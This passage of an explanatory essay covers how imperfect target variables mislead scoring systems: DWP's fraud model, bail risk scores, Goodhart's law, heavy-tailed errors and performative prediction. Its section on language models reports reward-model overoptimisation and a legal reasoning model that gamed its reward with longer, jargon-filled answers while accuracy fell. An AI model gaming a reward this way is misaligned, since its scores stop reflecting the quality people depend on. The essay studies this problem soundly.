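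The evidence on how results differ between groups is better. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis from February 2024 that found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it examined, including age, disability and nationality. DWP later published figures for the year to March 2025 in a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). In the table below, 2.80 means that the model referred requests from people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44.

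| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral led to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Did not report one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 far more often, and staff were much less likely to refuse them. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as reliable as those of UK nationals, but they were more than twice as frequent. In both groups, therefore, the share of requests that the model flagged and staff then approved was more than twice as large as in the comparison group. (The ratio for people aged 66 and over was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

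DWP treated a result as a good sign if both ratios moved in the same direction. Couples passed this test even though the model referred them almost as often as single people and their referrals were only a quarter as likely to end in refusal. The test seems too lenient because it doesn't account for the size of the difference.

The department concluded that there was minimal concern of discrimination but promised to retrain the model. It said that the model was about three times as effective at finding fraud as a control sample, that a person always made the decision, and that legitimate requests typically waited only one extra day. It also argued that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a high referral rate does not mean that a group's real members are more dishonest. But Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* puts the correctly flagged refusals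 at about 2,300 a year, or less than 0.2% of applications.

These figures are weaker evidence of label bias than the hospital study. A referral counts as "correct" if an employee refused the advance, so there is no independent measure of fraud to compare with the score. DWP does not tell reviewers which requests the model flagged, and it mixes in some that the model rated as low risk, which should reduce the score's influence on their decisions. But if staff tend to refuse people who struggle to provide documents, those referrals will still count as correct.

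Official scrutiny has left the question open. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry after DWP assured it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). That assurance concerns the model's inputs and is compatible with a referral ratio of 2.27. In October 2026 an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The reply gave no rates and stated that DWP does not use machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

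A target can be a good proxy for one purpose and a poor one for another. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* describes a trial of a model that helps choose existing claims for review, to reduce both fraud and incorrect payments. A label that combines fraud with honest mistakes is reasonable for finding overpayments, since DWP would want to correct them whatever the cause. But it is a poor proxy if staff take a flag as a sign of dishonesty.

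### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

American judges often see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use such scores. The judge wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime, but a common target variable is whether the police arrest him again.

An arrest depends on what a person does and on whether the police notice and act. Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and police arrest half of the reoffenders in one and 30% in the other. Even if the police never arrest an innocent person, the re-arrest rates are 10% and 6%. A perfect forecast of arrest would make the heavily policed neighbourhood look two-thirds more dangerous. Heavier policing therefore raises the scores of people who may be detained, unlike the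 hospital example, in which poor access lowered the scores of people who needed help.

Arrest is plausibly a poor proxy for offending. Coston cites 2021 work by Fogliato and colleagues that questions the proxy because its validity differs by race, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that recorded crime partly reflects closer scrutiny of some groups. The size of the problem is harder to establish than in the hospital research, where costs could be compared with blood tests, because there is no similar record of offences that never led to an arrest.

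### When a proxy is harmless

Some imperfect targets don't cause this problem. Suppose hospital clerks mistype some bills, too high as often as too low, and equally for all kinds of patient. Among patients with similar records, the errors average out to zero, so the error term in the formula disappears and more data brings the score closer to need. A shortfall that is the same for everyone is also harmless if the hospital selects patients by rank. If every patient had an access of 0.7, costs would be lower but the top 3% would be the same people. A hospital using a fixed cut-off would only have to lower it from 80 to 56.

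A proxy is safe if its error is unrelated to a person's group, the features in the model and the organisation's decisions. In the access example, the error is related to the person's group. This can happen even if the features contain no information about group membership, because overestimates for one group may cancel out underestimates for another, leaving a score that is right on average but wrong for both groups.

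The condition on features fails if, for instance, patients who live far from the hospital visit less often. A model that uses their addresses will forecast low costs for them and rank them as healthier than they are, whatever their race. The condition on decisions fails if last year's decision affected this year's record, as when a programme keeps a very ill patient out of hospital and so lowers her recorded costs.

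### Sorting the ways a target can fail

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) set out these problems in a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram includes the construct, the proxy, the decision, the features available to the model and the information that only the human decision-maker has. They derive five sources of bias from the diagram.

Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between a proxy and the construct it stands for, such as between cost and need or between arrest and offending. It can occur in any prediction task. The term covers errors related to group or to features, including the error in the access example.

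The other four arise only when the decision can affect the outcome or whether anyone observes it. Bail illustrates three of them. Selective labels arise because a court can see whether a defendant is re-arrested only if a judge released him. Selection bias arises because judges did not release people at random, so the data contains few outcomes for the groups they usually detained. Guerdan and colleagues cite evidence that models of re-arrest perform worse for groups whom judges historically denied bail. Confounding occurs if, for example, a judge detained someone because of his behaviour in court, which also bears on his risk but is missing from the files. Statistical corrections that use only the files then cannot fully repair the data.

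The remaining source, intervention effects, is clearer in health care. If a programme helped very ill patients stay well, a model trained on their records will give similar patients low scores, and they may lose the help that worked. Earlier work cited by Guerdan and colleagues finds that ordinary training underestimates risk for the high-risk people who would respond best to the intervention.

The framework shows where to look for bias, but not how large each bias is. DWP's model could have several of these biases at once, and the published ratios cannot separate them. The framework also distinguishes choosing the proxy (measurement) from forecasting it (prediction), and accuracy tests check only the forecast.

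Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues proposed for child welfare tools. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what concerns remain. Even if the hospital could forecast cost perfectly, it would still pass over the woman with a need of 100. The broadband provider could forecast every renewal correctly and still not know whether Anna is loyal.

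## Why does selecting hard on a score weaken it?

Even a proxy whose errors fall equally on all kinds of people can mislead an organisation that selects only the highest scorers. A customer may reach the top because she has a lot of what the score stands for or because a chance error raised her score, and the firm can't tell which.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link to the construct. In a regressional effect, choosing people with high scores also means choosing people with large errors in their favour. In an extremal effect, the people chosen are so unusual that the relationship between score and construct seen among ordinary people no longer holds. A causal effect occurs when the organisation's own action changes that relationship, and an adversarial effect occurs when people with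 other aims respond to the score. Regressional and extremal effects need no change in anyone's behaviour, so both can occur the first time a firm sorts its customers.

### Why top scores overstate loyalty

Suppose the broadband provider has 100,000 customers and wants to reserve its best service for the most loyal, whom it picks by CLV. Suppose too that someone could measure loyalty, and that its correlation with CLV is 0.7, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The table gives both in standard deviations above the average customer. It assumes they are jointly normal, so both follow a bell curve and average loyalty rises by 0.7 standard deviations for each extra standard deviation of CLV.

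| Customers chosen | Average score | Average loyalty | Shortfall | Chosen customers who are truly in the most loyal 10% or 1% | Correlation within the chosen group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 1.23 | 0.53 | 47% | 0.37 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.87 | 0.80 | 27% | 0.29 |

The stricter cut selects customers who are more loyal, and under these assumptions an even stricter one would select customers more loyal still. But the shortfall is always 30% of the score, so it grows with the score. The score also becomes worse at distinguishing between the chosen customers, since the correlation among them is less than half what it is in the whole customer base.

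If the firm gives a personal adviser to the 1,000 customers with the highest scores, believing they are its 1,000 most loyal, it is right about roughly 270 of them. Most of the others are quite loyal too, but about 730 of the 1,000 most loyal customers are left in the ordinary queue.

A well-made forecast already allows for this effect on the quantity it was built to predict. Fader and Hardie, for example, gave a subscriber who had renewed four times a lower value than one known to be steady. High scorers may therefore pay the amount forecast in pounds. A rank such as "our top 1%" includes no such allowance.

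### When the highest scorers are a different kind of customer

The regressional example assumed that the same straight line applied at every score. In this example, the provider instead surveys its customers and finds that average satisfaction is 5 out of 10 among those with a renewal probability of 0.6 and 8 among those with 0.9, with the rest on a straight line between these two points. Extending the line to a probability of 0.98 predicts a satisfaction of 8.8. The earlier formula gives such a customer a CLV of £550, compared with Anna's £330.

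But contented customers also move house, or move in with someone who already has broadband, so even a popular provider may lose one in ten of them each year. The people with a renewal probability of 0.98 may be mainly customers who have no other provider in their street or have forgotten they still pay for a line to an empty flat. If their satisfaction averages 4, a firm that raises its cut-off from £200 to £550 replaces customers like Anna with much less satisfied ones. Selecting harder then makes the chosen group worse, which a regressional effect alone would not do in the normal case.

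Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The model may be too simple, treating the lower part of a curve as a straight line. Or a different process may take over beyond some point, as when the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. In either case, surveying more ordinary customers would make the line more precise but would not show what happens beyond the range surveyed.

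### Errors with heavy tails

A few very large errors can do similar damage even if they occur at random. Suppose customers' true values follow a bell curve with an average of £300 and a standard deviation of £100. A billing fault has added £1,000 to the scores of 100 of the 100,000 customers, and all the other scores are exact.

The top 10% of customers by score have an average true value of £474, and the top 1% average £543. But in the top 0.1%, the faulty records fill all 100 places. Those customers have an average true value of £300, the same as everyone else, whereas the 100 customers with the highest true value average £637. Across the whole customer base, the correlation between score and true value is still 0.95, much higher than in the loyalty example.

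An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. (The billing fault only resembles this, because its errors have a fixed size.) When two heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large. A customer with an extremely high score therefore probably has a very large error.

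Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the gain from selection can disappear as an organisation keeps raising its cut-off. If the error is independent of the construct and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than the construct's, the average construct among those chosen falls back to the average for everybody. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, and the construct has no upper limit, the average construct among those chosen keeps rising without limit.

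A high correlation therefore doesn't ensure that the top of a ranking is reliable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse a construct with a maximum value and an error that follows a power law, a common type of heavy tail. They estimate that even with a correlation of 0.99, choosing fewer than about the top 14% can be counterproductive. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, by contrast, a correlation of 0.7 was enough for loyalty to keep rising.

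### Objectives that leave something out

An organisation may also perfectly measure some things it values and leave out the rest. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a person who wants more of several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources. She gives a machine an objective that counts only some of these attributes, and the machine maximises it.

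One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, good engagement, variety and the community's well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure.

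Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of variety and well-being, a total of 16. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement, the two measured quantities, helps at first, and the total reaches 20 when all four are at 5. The machine continues because its objective is still rising. It ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no variety or well-being, for a total of 14.1, which is less than at the start.

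In this example nothing falls below zero, which limits the loss. The theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further, and there total value eventually drops below any given level. This holds for every objective that leaves something out, but only under strong assumptions: the objective never changes, the machine optimises it fully, and pushing any attribute far enough in either direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad overall. Diminishing returns can satisfy the last assumption, because each extra unit of revenue becomes worth less relative to what the site gives up for it.

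The theorem doesn't establish how long the good phase lasts, which is what most organisations would want to know. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the decline that follows. If the machine can leave the omitted attributes untouched, a suitably chosen objective rises only when total value does. Designers can also keep revising the objective to count whatever matters most at the time, which works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to react.

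An objective that includes everything that matters may still weigh those things wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) responds to Neth's criticism that the theorem considers only objectives with something missing. In its example, a restaurant's software has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, but balances them differently from how the manager would. The software may buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible, sacrificing satisfaction completely. Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives can exist, but not that training is likely to produce them.

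### Measurements on language models

The clearest measurements of this effect come from language models, because researchers can control how strongly they optimise for a score and increase it step by step. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is the proxy, and people's real preferences are the construct.

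Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a "gold standard" in place of people. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models as proxies on most of those pairs. In one method of optimisation, a language model wrote *n* answers to a question, and the researchers selected the one the proxy scored highest. With *n* = 100, this is much like a firm picking its top 1% of customers. The largest test used *n* = 60,000.

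As the proxy score rose, the gold score first rose too and then fell. For this method, the researchers fitted the formula:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that differ by proxy. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at α/β, so moving twice as far as the peak loses the whole gain.

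Gao and colleagues argue that regressional effects with normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall, because the gold score would then have kept rising. They attribute it mainly to extremal effects. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then apply that rule to answers already far too long. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. The experiments used GPT-3-era models, and a model's preferences are only a stand-in for people's.

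Heavy tails are probably not the main cause, at least in the models that researchers have checked. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. If the errors were also independent of quality, the gold score should not have fallen. They therefore suspect that answers with large errors tend to be bad. They did not search every possible answer, and OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

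The problem persists in methods developed since 2022. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows the problem, but with diminishing returns. Newer reward models that reason before giving a score do better in validation tests, but this advantage often reverses once developers optimise another model against them.

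*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a severe case in which a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points during training. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, while only 4 changed the other way. Its answers grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon.

Accuracy was already falling between the early checks of the training run. From step 15 to step 45, the proxy score rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on a smaller test set dropped from 50% to 33%. This kind of training changes the answers a model produces, whereas ranking customers does not change the customers. A CLV ranking is therefore closer to Gao and colleagues' experiments with picking the best of *n* answers.

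### When a proxy survives

Some measures remain good after they become targets. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a proxy that overstates everyone's true score by the same amount. This leaves the ranking unchanged, as would an equal shortfall in every patient's recorded costs. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who identified conditions under which true quality rises steadily, rises and then falls, falls at once, or falls and then recovers as selection becomes stronger.

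For a single score, the effect of selecting hard depends heavily on the tails of the distributions. The table combines the counterexample with results from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who assume that the error is independent of the construct.

| Construct | Error | What happens to the construct as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Any | The same for everyone | Rises as much as it would under perfect measurement |
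| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising, but by less than the score |
| Has a maximum | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Has a maximum | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising, and the score becomes an excellent guide at the top |

The last row may matter for CLV if a few customers are worth far more than the rest. A ranking could then find them reliably, as long as the errors were less extreme than the differences between customers.

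Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption that the construct and the error are independent. They call an effect benign if the correlation between score and construct among those selected falls towards zero but the construct keeps rising, as in the loyalty example. When construct and error are jointly normal, the effect is benign even if the two are related, as long as the construct varies more than the error. When the error is heavy-tailed, a relationship between them can do much more harm. In one of their examples, the largest errors go with the smallest values of the construct, and strict selection drives the construct towards its minimum.

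The relationship must also hold among the people the firm selects. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that for language models, the proxy's accuracy among high-quality answers matters, not its overall accuracy. By the same reasoning, a firm that rewards its top 1% should check those 1,000 customers separately, because an average over all 100,000 could hide a billing fault or a group unable to leave. Anything else the firm values must be part of the objective, stay unaffected, or be visible enough for the firm to stop in time. Customers and staff must not respond to the score in ways that change what it measures.

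CLV comes fairly close to meeting these conditions when a firm uses it to cap advertising spending, because the firm wants profit and can check the forecast against later payments. A firm that uses CLV to find its most loyal 1% selects much harder and has no such check.

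## How does acting on a score change what it measures?

Picking the highest scorers can mislead a firm even if no customer changes their behaviour. Customers usually do change, because the firm picks them in order to treat them differently, and the treatment affects whether they stay and what they buy. The causal and adversarial effects on Manheim and Garrabrant's list then become relevant too.

### How a mistaken score can come true

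Clara and Dan are two more of the broadband provider's customers. Each would renew with probability 0.8 if the firm answered their calls promptly. With *m* = £60 and *d* = 10%, each is then worth 66/0.3 = £220. But a bank fault marks one of Dan's payments as late. The model puts his probability of renewing at 0.75, which gives him a score of £189, below the £200 he needs for the short queue. He now waits twenty minutes whenever he rings, and his probability of renewing falls to 0.7, which makes him worth 66/0.4 = £165.

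One departure proves little, but suppose the fault affected 1,000 customers like Dan. The model forecast 750 renewals, but only about 700 customers renewed. An analyst would conclude that the forecast was slightly too high, and after retraining the model would score these customers at £165. The payment records don't show that 800 would have renewed if they had been in the short queue. The firm loses too, because each of these customers is now worth £55 less to it.

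*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives a similar example from lending. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges her a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make a default more likely.

In medicine, acting on a score can shorten patients' lives. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of the side effects. The hospital reserves treatment for the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model then separates longer survivors from shorter ones better than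 before.

The next table shows this analysis for the broadband provider, where half the customers have high scores and half have low scores. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen customer who renews has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who leaves, with ties counting as half.

| What the firm does | High scorers who renew | Low scorers who renew | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
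| Ends quick service for low scorers | 90% throughout | 60%, then 50% | 70%, then 74% |
| Adds quick service for high scorers | 80%, then 90% | 60% throughout | 62%, then 70% |
| Calls low scorers and fixes their problems | 90% throughout | 60%, then 80% | 70%, then 60% |

Ranking accuracy rises both when the firm drives customers away and when it wins them over. It falls in the third case, where renewals increase the most. Interpreting a change in accuracy therefore requires knowing how the firm treated people beforehand.

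The proofs by van Amsterdam and colleagues cover only a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In their simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised ranking accuracy by more than 10 percentage points without extreme treatment effects. The simulations used no patient data, so they can't show how common such models are in hospitals.

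### What happened when a company changed its mailings

Mail-order companies provide field evidence, though it concerns advertising rather than service. *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies* (Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis, 2006) describes work with a company that, like most in its trade, chose whom to mail by how likely they seemed to order from the next catalogue. On average, each mailing went to 59% of its customers, but it went to 93% of some of the most valuable and 9% of some of the less valuable. A customer who rarely gets a catalogue has fewer occasions to buy, so the company's mailing decisions could partly explain her low value.

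The researchers built a model that also counted a catalogue's effect on later orders. They tested it for six months on 60,000 people who had bought something in the previous three years. They sorted these people into three groups by estimated value, then randomly assigned the people in each group to the new mailing policy or the old one. The table gives the difference the new policy made.

| Value at the start | Profit during the test | Estimated future value at the end | Total | Total the model predicted |
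|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −96% | +27% | +7% | +11% |
| Moderate | 0% | +14% | +10% | +5% |
| High | −26% | −15% | −16% | +3% |

Low-value customers received more catalogues. The extra mailing costs wiped out nearly all the profit from them during the test, but their estimated future value was 27% higher than under the old policy. This suggests that a low score was not a fixed trait. However, the gain is only an estimate, because the researchers had no record of what these customers bought after the test. Their model also uses past mailings as an input, so the extra catalogues might have raised the estimate without raising later sales.

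The result for high-value customers is better supported because much of the loss appeared in actual profit. The new policy sent them fewer catalogues, and they brought in 26% less over the six months. Even a good customer's record therefore depends on how the company treats her. The effect may have been temporary. In the last four weeks, the company sent this group 20% fewer catalogues than under the old policy and earned over 2% more from them, before mailing costs.

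*Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies* also cites the German company Rhenania as confirmation that mailing low-value customers can be profitable even when they are unlikely to order immediately. According to *Optimizing Rhenania's Mail-Order Business Through Dynamic Multilevel Modeling (DMLM)*, the company rose from fifth to second in its market after changing its mailing practices. A rise in market position can have many causes, so this is weaker evidence than the randomised test.

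More attention does not always raise a customer's value. *Dynamics of Retail Advertising* (Anderson, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2009) reports a field experiment in which advertising affected future sales, but its long-run effect on the best customers may have been negative. Some of them bought sooner instead of buying more. A firm that gives its highest scorers the most attention may be directing it where it does the least good.

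### Outcomes that nobody sees

Dan's firm at least records whether he renews, but a lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid. This selective-labels problem also arises when a judge detains a defendant.

A lender might accept applicants from any district where it expects fewer than 10% to default. In one district the true rate is 5%, but by bad luck three of the first 25 borrowers default. The lender estimates a 12% default rate and stops lending there. It then gets no new records from the district, so each time it retrains its model, it uses the same 25 loans and gets the same 12%.

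In another district the true default rate is 12%, but only one of the first 25 borrowers defaults. The lender estimates 4%, keeps lending, sees about 120 defaults in the next 1,000 loans and corrects its estimate. Errors in an applicant's favour tend to get corrected this way, but errors against an applicant can last indefinitely, and the lender's accuracy checks won't reveal them because they cover only the people it accepted.

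Inspections can go wrong in another way if an agency counts unchecked claims as honest. Suppose two towns each submit 10,000 benefit claims, of which 5% are false. The first model happens to assign 800 inspections to one town and 200 to the other, and inspectors find 40 false claims in the first town and 10 in the second. The agency divides these counts by all claims submitted and records fraud rates of 0.4% and 0.1%. The next model therefore rates the first town as four times as risky and assigns it even more inspections.

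Dividing by the number of inspections instead gives the correct rate, 5% in both towns. But this works only if inspectors choose claims at random within each town and both towns still get some inspections. Once the model sends all 1,000 inspections to the first town, there is no new rate for the second town to compare with the first.

The model in the catalogue test also lacked relevant data. It recommended sending fewer catalogues to the best customers, but the company had almost no experience of doing so. It had mailed them over 85% of the time, and nearly all the exceptions fell on nine of 108 mailing dates. Simester and colleagues blame this shortage of data for the 16% loss, where the model had predicted a 3% gain.

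An optimiser makes the shortage of observed outcomes worse because it picks whichever actions happen to look better in the data than they are. At the interest rate used in the test, the initial estimate of the new policy's value was $78.31 per customer, which fell to $67.76 after the researchers corrected for such errors. That was still higher than the old policy's $55.25, but the correction could not supply outcomes the company had hardly ever observed. To observe them, a firm must sometimes depart from its model's recommendations, for example by keeping a randomly chosen holdout group to which it does not apply the score.

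### Raising the score without raising what it stands for

A firm may also try to raise the number itself, as the broadband provider would if it made customers phone to cancel. Manheim and Garrabrant call this intervening on an intermediary, which is a step between the goal and the metric. Here the intermediary is the customer's decision whether to stay. A manager who alters the renewal records breaks the connection between that decision and the metric.

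Some interventions do a little good but still weaken the proxy. In one example, a teacher trains pupils in general test technique, which raises their marks on two different tests. Both sets of marks may be accurate, but they now correlate less closely because pupils differ less in a skill that affects both.

Customers, applicants and staff can also respond to a score. Gaming raises a person's score without changing what the score is meant to measure, whereas improvement changes both. An applicant might game her credit score by closing an unused card because she has heard that lenders count open accounts, or she might improve her finances by paying off a debt, which leaves her more money each month. Both could raise her score by the same amount.

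Later repayments can help to separate gaming from real improvement. Suppose 10% of people who score 600 default, compared with 5% of those who score 650. If people who moved from 600 to 650 still default at 10%, their higher scores came from gaming. If they default at 5%, the improvement looks real, though people who make the effort to raise their scores may have been more careful borrowers all along.

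In the best-known story of gaming, the cobra effect, British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The word "supposedly" is Manheim and Garrabrant's. The legal reasoning model in the previous section is a better-documented example, although it was software under training and not a person with a motive.

The closest evidence for improvement is a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, cited by Liu and colleagues, in which an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The students were responding to advice rather than a published score, but graduating is close to what the university wants for them. But an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested weak or no effects. A forecast changes little if nobody acts on it effectively,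 and caseworkers in one trial largely ignored a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers.

Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulations start from real data on borrowers, then let applicants change features such as the number of open credit lines, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. Whether each applicant defaults stays fixed, as is conventional in this kind of research, so the simulations leave out real improvement by design. Every applicant also shifts a given feature by the same amount, so the model they are responding to still ranks them in the same order. Gaming would damage a ranking more if some applicants found it easier than others, as they presumably do.

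### Accurate about a world the model helped to make

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The records that appear once an organisation starts using a model therefore depend on that model. A model is performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the records that its own use produces, so retraining it on them would return the same model.

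They illustrate this with a biased coin, which translates easily to broadband. Left alone, 60% of one group of customers and 40% of another would renew. The firm treats people better the higher their score, which moves each group's renewal rate by a fifth of the distance between its forecast and 50%. A first model forecasts 60% and 40%, so the actual rates become 62% and 38%. The firm retrains, and the forecasts of 62% and 38% produce rates of 62.4% and 37.6%. The process settles at:

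gap from 50% = 10 / (1 − 0.2) = 12.5 percentage points

The model now forecasts rates of 62.5% and 37.5% for the two groups, and the firm observes those same rates. The forecasts are therefore right on average for both groups, even though the firm's own actions caused a fifth of the difference between them.

A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest possible error. In this example, the average squared error is lowest if the model exaggerates, forecasting about 67% and 33% when the actual rates turn out to be about 63% and 37%. The forecasts are wrong for both groups, but the customers have become slightly more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, in which a firm reduces its error by finding out more about its customers, from steering, in which it pushes them towards what it predicted. An error rate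 alone doesn't show which the firm did.

The coin example has only one stable point, and retraining gradually corrects a mistaken first forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this happens if the error measure is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. A cut-off can easily break the second condition, because a one-pound difference near £200 moves a customer from a two-minute wait to a twenty-minute one.

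Dan has two stable scores. If the firm scores him at £220, he gets the short queue and renews with probability 0.8, which makes him worth £220. If it scores him at £165, he gets the long queue and renews with probability 0.7, which makes him worth £165. Either score is correct once the firm acts on it, and a bank fault decided which one he got. A score's stability therefore can't be evidence that it measures loyalty, or anything else about Dan apart from how the firm treats him.

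Theoretical work supports treating stability as weak evidence that a model is good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes settings in which stability is "a vacuous guarantee of performance", and gives an example in which methods that search for stable points select the model with the highest error on the data its own use produces. Stable points are also easy to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a model converges to one under any updating method whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, which is a standard requirement. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape its own data and still make predictions that no feasible computation could distinguish from the true outcomes.

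Even if a firm cares only about renewals and predicts exactly that, its forecasts will still influence renewals, so the effect does not depend on a bad proxy. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore warns against treating performative prediction as a repackaging of Goodhart's law. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out, the framework makes assumptions about how smoothly the data respond, not about what people want, so it does not by itself distinguish gaming from improvement.

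### When a good model looks wrong

Organisations often make a forecast to prevent what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors who predict a medical condition early enough to stop it. If they do stop it, the patient stays well and the warning looks like a false alarm.

In the third row of the broadband table, the firm calls customers whose renewal probability is below 0.7 and fixes whatever is annoying them, and Ben's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Ranking accuracy drops from 70% to 60%, so a manager who watched only that figure might scrap a policy that was working.

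Retraining doesn't solve this, because the new model learns from customers who were called. Customers like Ben now look safe, so the firm stops calling them and they go back to 60%. The next model picks up that change, and the firm starts calling again. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which retraining alternates between two answers forever and no stable point exists. The firm needs one forecast of what Ben would do without a call and another of what he would do with one.

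Calibration is no safer as a test. A model is calibrated if its scores match actual rates, so that 60% of the people it scores at 0.6 renew. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after launch, either decisions stayed the same or the changes made no difference to outcomes. If customers with Ben's score of 0.6 still renew 60% of the time after the firm calls them, the calls haven't raised renewals and the firm has wasted the money it spent on them.

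People can also use this argument to excuse bad models. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Liu and colleagues report that in an external check it missed 67% of patients who had sepsis, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful treatment could lower a model's measured accuracy in such cases. Suppose 100 patients are heading for sepsis, the model flags 70, and prompt treatment prevents it in 55 of those. Then 45 patients still develop sepsis, and the model missed 30 of them, so its measured miss rate is also 67%.

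But a model that fails to recognise sepsis would produce the same figure, and Liu and colleagues take it as a sign of poor performance. More accuracy data from the same hospitals would not show which explanation is right. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns some clinicians to use the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians work without it.

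## Why do good intentions not prevent it?

A firm can build a score in order to treat its customers better, test it carefully, and still end up sorting them by something else. The argument for why this happens has four steps:

1. Training fits a model to its target variable, whatever the developers hoped to find out.
2. Developers usually choose the target from data the organisation already holds.
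3. They test the model against that same target.
4. The people who use the score see a number but not the choices behind it.

The first step is true almost by definition. The other steps describe how people tend to work, so they have exceptions, and good intentions can make a difference in those cases.

### What training leaves out

Suppose two broadband providers hold identical records. One wants to thank its loyal customers, and the other wants to find people who will put up with a higher price. Both train a model to predict whether a customer renews within a year. A common method picks the model *f* that minimises:

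average of (y − f(x))²

Here *y* is 1 if a past customer renewed and 0 if she left, and *x* is her records. With the same settings, the two firms get the same model, which gives Anna a 0.9 chance of renewing. The formula has no term for loyalty or tolerance of high prices, so neither firm's purpose affects the result.

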